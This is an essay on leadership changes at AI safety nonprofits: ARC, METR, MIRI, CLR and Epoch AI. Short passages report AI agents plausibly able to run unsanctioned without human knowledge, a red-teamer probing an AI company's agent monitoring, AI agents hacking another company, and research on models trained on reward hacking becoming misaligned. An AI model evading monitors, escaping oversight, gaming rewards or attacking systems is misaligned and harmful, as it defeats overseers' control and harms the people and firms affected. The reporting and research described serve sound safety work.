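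ARC had paused hiring before Christiano left. It reported the pause in a January 2024 update to a recruitment notice on its blog, three months before the government announced his appointment. His departure therefore does not explain the team's small size in 2024.

By the end of 2025 ARC was recruiting again and could attract candidates without Christiano. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a researcher with a background in statistical physics describes spending two weeks there that December. Winer had invited the researcher after they met at a workshop on AI and physics, and ARC's staff supplied small research problems suited to a physicist. The researcher found that ARC ran much like a university computer science lab, with individual projects and regular meetings to deal with whatever was holding them up. New researchers typically came for ten weeks, then took a permanent job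 if both sides were happy.

Ten weeks of joint work looks like a workable replacement for a founder's personal judgment of candidates, since it should reveal more than an interview with even a very good judge of talent. But it's slow, and several staff have to spend time supervising each visitor, which may be one reason ARC remained small.

ARC's finances during these two years are harder to assess. ARC could evidently pay five researchers and several other staff, though perhaps partly with money it had raised earlier.

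### Why Christiano came back

When Christiano announced his return, he explained that he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if existing methods for aligning and controlling AI fail. He estimated a 20–30% chance that those methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He sees most current research as trying to influence what models learn in training, block harmful behavior, or detect it, and he thinks many of these methods could fail together. For example, models might learn to seek reward however developers adjust their training, and human supervisors might become unable to recognize harmful actions even when another AI system points them out.

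The approach assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. If this second assumption holds, an automated search similar to the one that trains a network could also find explanations for what the network does. Christiano draws some encouragement from mathematics, where people have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered, but he puts the odds that the second assumption holds at less than even.

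Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, make the methods work for models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about a model's behavior that sampling cannot. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking over. Allowing for the likelihood of failure and some smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower that risk by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

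ARC is now making a specific bet that evidence could prove wrong. If the bet fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which is roughly the first half of 2027 counting from mid-2026. ARC could still be uncertain after that.

These figures are Christiano's personal estimates, and he published them in a post that also advertised jobs at ARC, so he had reason to make the work sound worthwhile. But a 10% chance of success is a modest claim for a recruiting post, and he turned down other options.

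He promised to make ARC's agenda his main focus for six months, and said he might later spend more time advising governments and AI developers again. He was still working for CAISI one day a week. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. To limit conflicts of interest, he takes no part in any of CAISI's model evaluations or in its work on OpenAI.

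ARC is trying to free up some of Christiano's time. He advertised for a chief of staff to manage hiring, communication, funding and everything else except the direction of the research, and for someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible. Both hires should help ARC grow, but they leave the research agenda with Christiano. If he cuts back his hours in 2027, ARC will again rely on Hilton for research leadership.

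### Whether ARC still needed its founder

The events fit two readings. Either ARC proved that it could run without Christiano, or his return shows that it still depended on him.

The research supports the more favorable reading. If staff miss a founder most when choosing new problems, 2025 was the real test of ARC's independence, and its researchers did well. Within about a year of Christiano's departure they had settled on a more precise goal, and they soon had results. Christiano evidently approved, because the specific, testable bet he gave as a reason for coming back is the one ARC developed while he was away. If he had thought his successors had gone wrong, he would more likely have changed the direction or stayed away.

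But ARC's circumstances were unusually favorable. Its new leader was a colleague who already knew the agenda, and its founder was still close enough to do joint research. The founder was also away for only two years, whereas the losses that Azoulay and colleagues measured took three to four years to show clearly, so ARC may have got its founder back before the worst damage appeared.

The argument that ARC still depended on Christiano is stronger for growth. ARC had five full-time researchers late in Hilton's time, and Christiano predicted rapid growth "over the next few months" only when he returned. The work that needed the broadest understanding of alignment had barely advanced. Christiano also came back as chief executive, although he could have joined as a researcher and left Hilton in charge. Presumably he and the board thought ARC would do better with him leading it.

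Christiano's return alone is weak evidence of how ARC was doing, because founders come back both to rescue failing organizations and to join ones that have become exciting places to work. He described ARC as an exceptional opportunity. He would probably have written this in either case, since leaders who are recruiting rarely say that their organization is in trouble, but ARC's progress in 2025 makes the description believable.

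On balance, ARC could do good research during Christiano's two-year absence, but it is doubtful whether it could have expanded or filled the gaps in its agenda without him. Its dependence on him was therefore real but limited. If ARC hires quickly over the next year and makes progress on the neglected parts of its plan, his absence was probably holding it back. If it grows no faster than before, the obstacle may have been the difficulty of the mathematics or a shortage of people who can do it. There is little evidence so far, and on November 12, 2026, the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's overview.

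### METR since the spin-out

METR has grown much larger than the organization it came from. In October 2024, ten months after the spin-out, it announced about $17 million in funding from the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by the nonprofit TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), this was its share of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. By November 2026, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. Its supporters included several large foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it had a contract with the European AI Office.

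METR has also gained access to AI companies that few outsiders have. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the main finding, which was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. METR also investigated, at OpenAI's invitation, an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and published the investigation in August 2026.

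No one can know how the team would have done as part of ARC, and demand for independent testing of AI models would probably have grown either way. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models, and its highest priority is keeping its assessments impartial. Its impartiality would be harder to defend if it still belonged to a charity whose executive director sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano is no longer affiliated with METR.

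In 2024, soon after the spin-out, METR's president, Emma Abele, became executive director and Barnes became head of research, as METR announced on its website. By 2026 Barnes was running the organization again, as CEO. She had stayed on the staff throughout, so METR, unlike ARC, has never been without its founder.

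## A new chief executive while the founders stay: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins and has worked there ever since, while other people have run it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists four leaders before Malo Bourgon: Tyler Emerson, Michael Vassar, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares.

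An organization avoids most of the losses that follow a departure when its founder stays, but the founder can still lose faith in the work, as happened at MIRI. Between 2020 and 2024, MIRI gave up most of its research agenda, even though Yudkowsky and Soares, who had done the most to shape that agenda, were still there. MIRI changed its chief executive in the middle of this period, so it is hard to separate the effects of the new leader from those of the new direction.

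### The 2015 handover

Muehlhauser left MIRI to return to research. He was a researcher there in 2011 when the board asked him to run the organization, and he later recalled being reluctant to give up that work (Muehlhauser, 2015, *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*). His new job at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, began on June 1, less than four weeks after the announcement.

The board, including Muehlhauser, unanimously backed Soares as his successor. Soares had been a researcher at MIRI for about a year, after working as a software engineer at Google. Muehlhauser promised to teach him everything he had learned about running a research institute and to remain a close adviser.

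In his second week in the job, Soares took questions from readers in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* and listed three of those lessons: to automate or outsource routine work, to always attack the biggest constraint, and to rely more on advice from people who have done something similar than on his own theories. He said it remained to be seen whether he had learned them. He expected MIRI to work more with mainstream academics under his leadership, but thought Muehlhauser would probably have made the same change.

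The handover took much of Soares's time away from research. He was the primary author of most of MIRI's technical agenda, according to its *Our Team*, and he expected to spend far less time on mathematics as executive director. The research team had only three people at that point, with a fourth due in August.

Soares kept MIRI's existing research direction when he became chief executive. The research concerned "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. To explain why this theory was needed, Soares said that even with unlimited computing power, he wouldn't know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Such problems were MIRI's main focus from 2013 to 2017, and he took over halfway through that period.

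Soares soon began handing over management to make more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. In 2016 he made Bourgon, who had joined in early 2012, chief operating officer and second-in-command. Bourgon took charge of finances, events, the operations staff and internal systems. MIRI said at the time that Bourgon had built nearly all of those systems himself or with his colleague Alex Vermeer. When he became CEO, Bourgon had been doing much of the job for about seven years.

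### The 2023 restructuring

MIRI tried the new arrangement from February 2023, made it official in June and announced it in October. The trial let the board reverse the change quietly if it went badly. It also meant outsiders learned who was running MIRI about eight months after the staff did, and MIRI admitted the announcement was overdue.

| Person | Before the change | After the change | In 2026 |
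|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | CEO | CEO |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, board member | President, board member | President, board member |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior research fellow, board member | Also board chair | On the staff and the board |
| Edwin Evans | Board chair | Board member | Board member |
| Alex Vermeer | Ran the operations team | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer |
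| Jimmy Rintjema | Ran business operations | Chief financial officer | Chief financial officer |
| Lisa Thiergart | New to MIRI | Research manager | No longer leads research |
| Gretta Duleba | New to MIRI | Communications manager | Yudkowsky's executive assistant |

MIRI presented the change partly as making job titles match what people already did. Soares had concentrated on research and strategy for years, while Bourgon ran the organization day to day. But Bourgon also gained a lot of authority over decisions.

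In his own statement, Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", but he also wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths ahead. He thought public concern about AI had since opened new social and political possibilities, and that Bourgon was better placed to take advantage of them.

A reader asked why MIRI would make the status quo permanent if morale was low. Bourgon replied that "status quo" referred to the management work he had taken on as chief operating officer. Soares had still been in charge and had strongly influenced the culture.

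Bourgon also explained why morale was low. Most of the staff thought humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI were poor, and the situation had come to feel worse. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had been most optimistic about and had found nothing to replace it. Both showed their despair openly, which was hard on a small organization because they were its chief executive and founder. Bourgon thought he was better suited than Soares to some parts of managing people, and hoped he could improve morale.

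This is a reasonable answer to the reader's question, but it also suggests that a new chief executive could fix only part of the problem. Although Soares would no longer set the tone as the person in charge, Yudkowsky would still be there, and a better manager could not supply a promising research direction.

The restructuring also divided control over research money. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each a separate budget for it, in addition to the research MIRI funded as a whole. This unusual arrangement let a project go ahead even if only one of the three believed in it, but it also meant that the chief executive did not control all the research spending and that a project with one backer could end when that person lost interest. A MIRI employee who answered questions about *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* similarly said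 that different people champion different projects, and that a project has a chance only if someone with a clear vision owns it.

### The end of the old research agenda

MIRI's leaders began losing confidence in their research well before 2023. In 2017 they had started new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, writing up its views and supporting its older research on a smaller scale.

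Bourgon set out a new strategy in early 2024. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research. He expected policy and communication to take priority. MIRI gave two main reasons. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and they had found the public and politicians more receptive than expected. For example, Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

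Bourgon saw some of this interest himself at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's plans had changed by then, but Bourgon's written statement for the event, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), still described MIRI as studying the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

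MIRI's senior people did not all agree with the strategy. Soares and Yudkowsky held a more extreme view, that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance human cognition. Thiergart, the new research manager, by contrast, thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation and persuade government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, and less reliance on philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

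MIRI published her dissent in the strategy document, and she got part of what she wanted. In February 2024 she founded MIRI's technical governance team, which studies questions such as how governments could verify that nobody is breaking an agreement to stop AI development.

MIRI's agent foundations team left the organization at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. Senior leaders considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and with legal and administrative support from MIRI, but decided against both. An employee commented that MIRI's leaders did not, between them, have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it.

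Abram Demski, a researcher on the team, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" it. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported losing much of the research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future and then to job and grant applications. More than a month after leaving, Demski still had no secure funding and was asking readers for monthly donations.

One outside supporter at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, but after talking to the researchers concluded that they would be better off with their own budget and agenda than inside an organization that had no hope for their work. The supporter was helping them look for a legal home, but the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

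METR was in a much stronger position when it left ARC than MIRI's team was, because METR already had its own leader and staff. MIRI's team had depended on two senior sponsors who were not going with it. If a small charity might one day stop believing in one of its programs, giving that program its own leader and funders early could make a later split much easier.

MIRI was still supporting a small amount of alignment research in late 2025. Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, who had worked on the mathematical agenda, were still on MIRI's team page in spring 2026. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demski, whom MIRI had earlier listed alongside them, were no longer on it.

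### New teams and a book

MIRI spent much of 2024 recruiting and training people for its new strategy, which seems to have left it with few visible results for most of the year. When it published a year-end update, a reader complained that the update contained hardly anything about what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team accepted the criticism and explained that much of the staff's energy had gone into "revving up", which included building new teams, moving to a larger office and starting projects that were not yet public. MIRI was not making a formal appeal for money, and the same employee thought it reasonable for donors to wait until it did.

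The technical governance team was the quickest to produce work. Within a few months it had sent comments to NIST and to four US senators working on AI rules. In 2025 it published a research agenda and drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. One of its members, Peter Barnett, had joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment, so not every alignment researcher lost their job when MIRI changed direction.

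The communications team had the more ambitious goal of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In 2025 MIRI organized the team around a single project, the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book came out in September and reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

The book's influence is harder to measure than its sales and publicity. Reviewers were divided, and producing and promoting the book cost far more than MIRI earned from it. MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had found the book valuable, but polite remarks from politicians do not mean that an international treaty is close.

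MIRI's staff changed more in composition than in number. The team was largest in 2020, when spending peaked at $7.7 million. Spending fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, after MIRI scaled back its research. The 2024 tax return lists 28 employees over the whole year, and the team page in spring 2026 lists 26 people, most of whom work on communication, governance or operations. MIRI was planning further growth, and at the end of 2025 it advertised for two to eight more communications staff.

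Neither of the two senior managers hired in 2023 still holds the same job. The technical governance team's staff page lists Thiergart as its former research lead. MIRI's *Gretta Duleba* describes Duleba as a former full-time communications manager who now works as Yudkowsky's executive assistant. All five people at the top have been at MIRI for more than a decade. The restructuring kept these veterans together but was less successful at establishing a layer of managers below them, who would be the most obvious candidates to run MIRI one day.

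### Paying for the change

After large cryptocurrency donations in 2021, MIRI had about $20 million in reserve when it announced the new leadership in October 2023. This was enough to replace much of its program without first seeking donors' approval. By the end of 2024 the reserves were down to about $16 million. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to finish the year with $10 million. It aims to hold two years of spending in reserve, and its central estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, so it was $6 million short of that target.

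MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years. A year earlier, MIRI staff had said they did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communication and policy work. The results were somewhat encouraging. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched the first $1.6 million. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the goal. Returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals, but new donors outnumbered them 195 to 155.

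Two large gifts then solved the problem. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI said the new money had roughly tripled its reserves.

| | Amount | Years of spending at $8 million a year |
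|---|---|---|
| Expected reserves at the end of 2025, before the fundraiser | $10.0 million | 1.3 |
| With the fundraiser | $13.4 million | 1.7 |
| With the fundraiser and the two later gifts | $26.3 million | 3.3 |

These sums don't account for whatever MIRI spent while the money was coming in. MIRI's position also depends heavily on a few donors' decisions. Two donors gave almost four-fifths of the $16.3 million, and without their gifts MIRI would have been below its two-year target and planning to spend much of 2026 raising money.

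The donations show that MIRI can pay for its new strategy, but they are weak evidence about donors' confidence in Bourgon. More than two years had passed since Bourgon took over, MIRI's mission had changed in practice, and Yudkowsky and Soares had just published a bestseller. A weak cryptocurrency market may also have held down donations.

### What the new chief executive changed

In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan Stewart (2024) described the change of leadership as "coinciding" with the change of strategy, but did not suggest that one had caused the other. Strategy and leadership had usually changed at different times earlier in MIRI's history, which helps to separate them.

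| Year | New chief executive? | New strategy? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No | Yes | Under Muehlhauser, MIRI concentrates on mathematical research |
| 2015 | Yes | No | Soares takes over and continues that research |
| 2017 | No | Yes | Under Soares, MIRI turns to engineering-heavy projects |
| 2020 | No | Yes | Soares and Yudkowsky lose hope in those projects; MIRI begins to cut back |
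| 2023 | Yes | Yes | Bourgon takes over; MIRI turns to communication and policy |

MIRI made three of these four changes of strategy without changing its chief executive, and it kept its strategy through the 2015 handover. It would therefore probably have turned to communication and policy under Soares as well. He shared the pessimism about research that led to that turn, and he later co-wrote the book at the center of the new program. The release of ChatGPT and the reaction to Yudkowsky's article did not depend on who was managing MIRI.

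At most, Bourgon, the new chief executive, failed to prevent the agent foundations team's departure, which was already likely. MIRI had begun scaling back alignment research in late 2020, more than two years before the trial handover, and it said the team left because the two original sponsors had lost hope. Bourgon could perhaps have saved the team, since he was one of the senior leaders and had his own research budget in 2023.

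The change of strategy may even have influenced the choice of chief executive, because Soares's case for Bourgon rested partly on the new political opportunities. If so, a simple comparison of MIRI before and after 2023 would credit or blame Bourgon for conditions that contributed to his appointment.

Bourgon more likely contributed to how well MIRI carried out the strategy. Under him it established two new teams, built relationships with policymakers and launched a successful book, without losing any of its top leaders. These are impressive results for an organization that had recently been short of morale and ideas. But 2024 was slow, and the two managers who were supposed to strengthen the new structure left their posts. Soares might have done as well, but he was in a better position than most people to judge, and in 2023 he thought he wouldn't.

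### Whether MIRI depends less on Yudkowsky and Soares

MIRI no longer needs either man to manage it. This was largely true before 2023, since Bourgon had run its daily operations for years, but the change made his authority formal.

MIRI has also spread some of its outside relationships among more people. Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance researchers have handled most of its contact with policymakers and national security officials. In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and Aaron Scher, a governance researcher, was invited to speak to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers. In 2026 MIRI's writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. Much of this work could continue if Yudkowsky left.

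MIRI probably depends more on the public reputations of Yudkowsky and Soares than it used to. When it was mainly a research organization, some of its standing came from other people's papers, such as Garrabrant's work on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Its public campaign in 2025 relied mostly on a book by the two men and on interviews with them. MIRI recognizes this to some extent, since it wants to recruit more spokespeople.

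The founder's reputation can also put people off. A commenter on the 2025 fundraiser argued that Yudkowsky responded badly to disagreement, that this had become part of MIRI's culture, and that it would do more damage now that MIRI's main job was persuasion. The commenter later warned that some of these recollections were unreliable, and a MIRI employee disputed the criticism of Yudkowsky's views on AI. But it is plausible that a widely disliked founder does more harm to a group seeking broad political support than to a research group, which can get by if its research is good.

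Control over strategy has hardly changed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold two of the five seats on the board, and Bourgon has none. The chair of a US charity usually has one vote like any other director, so Yudkowsky's promotion to chair mainly acknowledged the influence he already had. When Scher wrote a policy statement for MIRI in 2026, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky all endorsed it on the organization's behalf, although at most charities the chief executive's signature alone would have been enough.

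Having two influential people also gives MIRI only limited protection, because both can change their minds together. Yudkowsky and Soares lost hope in the same research at roughly the same time, so having two sponsors did little to help the agent foundations team.

MIRI copes well with such reversals. Bourgon wrote in the 2024 strategy that if a typical MIRI belief or plan turns out to be wrong, the organization should drop it. The employee who discussed the fundraiser called MIRI "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the ship whose planks were all replaced over time. This flexibility has helped MIRI survive for 26 years, but it is less reassuring for the people who work on any one program. MIRI could probably now get through the departure of either Yudkowsky or Soares, but if both lost faith in the current campaign, the communications staff would have little more protection than the agent foundations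 researchers had in 2024.

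## Leaders who leave because they disagree with the mission

When Yudkowsky and Soares lost faith in MIRI's research, they stayed and MIRI changed its work. Jesse Clifton, by contrast, stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025 because he no longer believed in its work. The board still did, so CLR kept its mission. Three months later, a co-founder and several colleagues left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, for a startup that many people in AI safety considered harmful.

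### Clifton's doubts about CLR's work

Clifton had concluded that people are "clueless" about whether to expect work against s-risks to reduce suffering or add to it.

CLR wants to change how advanced AI systems will behave. Research on how these systems bargain, for example, might help them settle disputes without carrying out terrible threats. But it might also help someone build one that makes threats more effectively, or lead a company to adopt a policy that backfires. Any such project has many side effects, probably including some that nobody has thought of.

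A vaccination charity has side effects too, but its main effect is large and it can count the results. CLR is trying to prevent outcomes that are already very unlikely. Even a successful project would lower their probability only slightly, so a small side effect in the wrong direction could cancel the benefit, and CLR might never find out.

Suppose a project lowers the probability of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems by 1 to 10 in a million, while its side effects raise that probability by 1 to 10 in a million. The net effect could be anything from a reduction of 9 in a million to an increase of 9 in a million. One researcher might guess 6 for the benefit and 5 for the harm and go ahead, while another might guess 5 and 6 and stop. If the evidence doesn't favor either guess, the argument goes, nobody should base a decision on one of them. The best available answer is the whole range,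 which gives no reason to prefer doing the project to not doing it.

That last step is the controversial one. On a more conventional view of rational choice, people who have to act should settle on a single estimate, however shaky, and follow it. The argument removes the reason for choosing CLR's work over something else, which is serious for a charity that asks people for money and years of their careers. It doesn't show that CLR should have stopped, because stopping a project also has unknown long-term effects.

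Clifton thought the argument might apply to any attempt to improve total welfare, which would include most AI safety work. He took a part-time job at Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker, to lead its animal welfare grants and help with its AI grants. He thought animal welfare fit his overall moral views better, but he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem.

The three other members of CLR's conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. The team's agreement is some evidence for the view, because its work included examining such arguments. But the four researchers were close colleagues who had discussed the question for about a year, so they probably influenced one another.

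### Two handovers in one year

Clifton's doubts narrowed the choice of successor, since the conceptual team no longer shared the organization's priorities and anyone from it would have been an awkward person to lead. Both new leaders came from other teams. Tristan Cook, who had run community building for a few months, became managing director, and Mia Taylor, who led empirical research, became interim research director. Both first came to CLR as summer research fellows, Cook in 2021 and Taylor in 2022.

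Cook and Taylor agreed with Clifton that long-term consequences are hard to predict, that CLR was probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of s-risks makes it hard to find interventions that reliably help. But they still thought CLR should continue, and said their first priority was to decide on its direction. Clifton stayed on part-time, mostly to help with the handover, and is now a trustee.

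Taylor's four months of exploring other options would have ended around May 2025, but Taylor didn't leave until August. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later described Taylor as research director, without the word "interim", so Taylor may have agreed to keep the job for longer before deciding to leave. Having two leaders made CLR more likely to lose at least one, but losing one within seven months was quick.

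Cook then ran CLR alone, and Niels Warncke, a summer fellow the year before, took charge of empirical research. Amrit Sidhu-Brar also moved to an advisory role after four years on the operations team, and Abraham Rowe worked as a part-time chief operating officer throughout 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The new leaders therefore had to choose a direction while CLR was losing much of its practical experience.

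### What CLR lost and what it kept

Community building suffered most. CLR kept the essential parts going during the transition but gave the rest lower priority. It blamed staff departures in both 2024 and 2025, so the problems began before Clifton stepped down. Promoting Cook probably made them worse, because Cook had been running the team.

The summer fellowship reflects the drop and a partial recovery, with CLR listing ten fellows for 2023, ten for 2024, four for 2025 and eight for 2026. Cook, Taylor, Warncke and DiGiovanni all joined CLR through this program, so a few small cohorts could leave CLR short of future leaders as well as junior researchers.

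CLR's research held up better. Much of its empirical work in 2025 was on AI "personas", the characters that language models seem to adopt. CLR studies malicious ones because it thinks they could lead to especially bad outcomes. It contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, then helped show that training on examples of reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) can also cause such misalignment. Another CLR study found that this can happen even when the training examples contain no bad behavior.

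CLR also led work on "inoculation prompting", which adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the unwanted behavior. This makes the model less likely to behave that way without the instruction. Anthropic found the technique also worked against misalignment caused by reward hacking. Some of CLR's 2025 research probably began under Clifton, but the results suggest the empirical team did not depend much on him.

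The conceptual researchers continued to work on bargaining, particularly on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the way parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, two AI systems might agree that if their negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. CLR began drafting policies that would make AI systems more likely to bargain this way, and aimed to propose them to AI companies. It also studied when such proposals could undermine this kind of bargaining.

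Clifton's objection thus became part of the research. In a third line of work, which it calls strategic readiness, CLR studies when and how anyone can intervene against s-risks without a serious chance of making things worse. For 2026, CLR planned to apply this to its own work on personas and bargaining by looking for ways that work might backfire and for events that would show it was time to act. This is a sensible response to the argument, but it may not be enough, because a longer list of known dangers will be of limited help if the main problem is considerations that nobody has thought of.

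At the end of 2025, CLR was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, another researcher for strategic readiness and someone to run community building. By late 2026 it had a research community manager, four empirical researchers and two conceptual ones.

DiGiovanni leads the work on bargaining and is the only one of the four conceptual researchers from January 2025 still on the staff. He either changed his mind about cluelessness or found a reason to do the work despite it. CLR doesn't explain why Leskelä and Macé are absent, so we can't assume they left over the same argument. Daniel Tan, whom CLR hired from the 2025 fellowship, is also missing from the list. CLR has kept its mission and most of its research subjects, but few of the people who developed them.

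### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch collects data on AI models, chips and data centers, and tests what AI systems can do. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, seven people founded the organization in 2022, including Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. In April 2025 Besiroglu, its associate director, launched Mechanize with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Barnett had already left Epoch, and that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

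In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that one co-founder, Besiroglu, and three other employees left. Some accounts instead describe the departure of several founders.

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practice whole jobs by trial and error, including using a computer, working with others and coping with interruptions. The company's stated goal is to automate the entire economy, and it measured its potential market by the roughly $60 trillion the world's workers earn each year. Besiroglu told *The New York Times* that Mechanize wanted to do this "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*.

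### The critics' case

Many critics objected to the startup itself. *You Better Mechanize*, a post by the blogger thezvi, collects their reactions. Anthony Aguirre praised the founders' work at Epoch but expected that automating most labor would be a great loss for most people and would hasten a runaway increase in AI abilities. Richard Ngo was especially troubled that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that experience to speed up AI. Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor".

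Others worried about the effect on Epoch and groups like it. Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that forecasting groups need staff with varied opinions and outsiders who share information freely, and that both are harder to get if employees might use what they learn to profit from the AI boom. Leong thought Epoch's work was very good, but that the case for funding it was now significantly weaker.

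Leong proposed that such groups take more care over whom they hire. A reader objected that if a forecasting group hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon, its forecasts will reflect that view. Leong replied that this wasn't the proposal, and that honest and responsible people with very different views could still be worth hiring. That standard is hard to apply, because Besiroglu and colleagues probably thought they were acting responsibly.

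There was also a dispute about donors' money. In early 2023 Epoch AI was raising $6.07 million to fund its work through September 2025. Its *Epoch Impact Report 2022* told donors that it wanted to "enable better governance" as AI changed the economy. One commenter asked whether a charity whose views shift before it has spent a grant should offer to return the rest, but acknowledged the good counterargument that donors had paid for data and forecasts and had received them.

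### The leavers' reply

Barnett defended Mechanize in the discussion under Leong's post. He argued that faster progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and he saw no predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. Clifton also thought long-term effects were hard to predict, but came to a very different conclusion about what to work on.

Mechanize's founders also expected fairly slow progress, with AI able to do everything a remote worker does arriving only around 2040 to 2045. As thezvi pointed out, much of the disagreement depends on how soon superhuman AI arrives. Automating ordinary jobs brings benefits now at little extra risk if superhuman AI is decades away, but it leaves people less time to prepare if superhuman AI is close. AI has advanced quickly since the founders made their forecast, which makes this part of their defense less convincing.

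Besiroglu answered the charge of betrayal by denying that the founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed. He said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Oliver Habryka disagreed, and pointed to Sevilla's recent statement that he took AI risks seriously. But that doesn't show what Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett had promised anyone.

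In November 2025, the founders published a longer reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that their critics had no standard argument to answer, so they responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they thought offered little evidence for the claim in its title.

### How Epoch responded

Epoch reposted the startup's launch announcement and wished the founders luck, which at least one critic took as an endorsement. Sevilla said he would stay at Epoch. He also said that he had become more skeptical of AI risk over the years and favored faster development, but that these were his personal views and his staff held a range of others. His statement can't have reassured anyone who hoped that only the people leaving held such views.

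In June 2025 Sevilla said that Epoch is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down if their main purpose is to inform the public. Epoch is not meant to be an incubator for companies, but Sevilla considered it natural for staff to leave for projects based on their own beliefs. One of his examples was Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder who had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. If former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, Epoch may negotiate a fair price.

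A reader of *What is Epoch?* pointed out a weakness in this defense. Epoch's mission rests on the belief that people who know more about AI will make better decisions, but three people who knew far more than most had just made a decision the reader considered terrible. Three cases can't refute Sevilla's claim, which was only that decisions would improve on average, but they do show that people with the same data can want opposite things.

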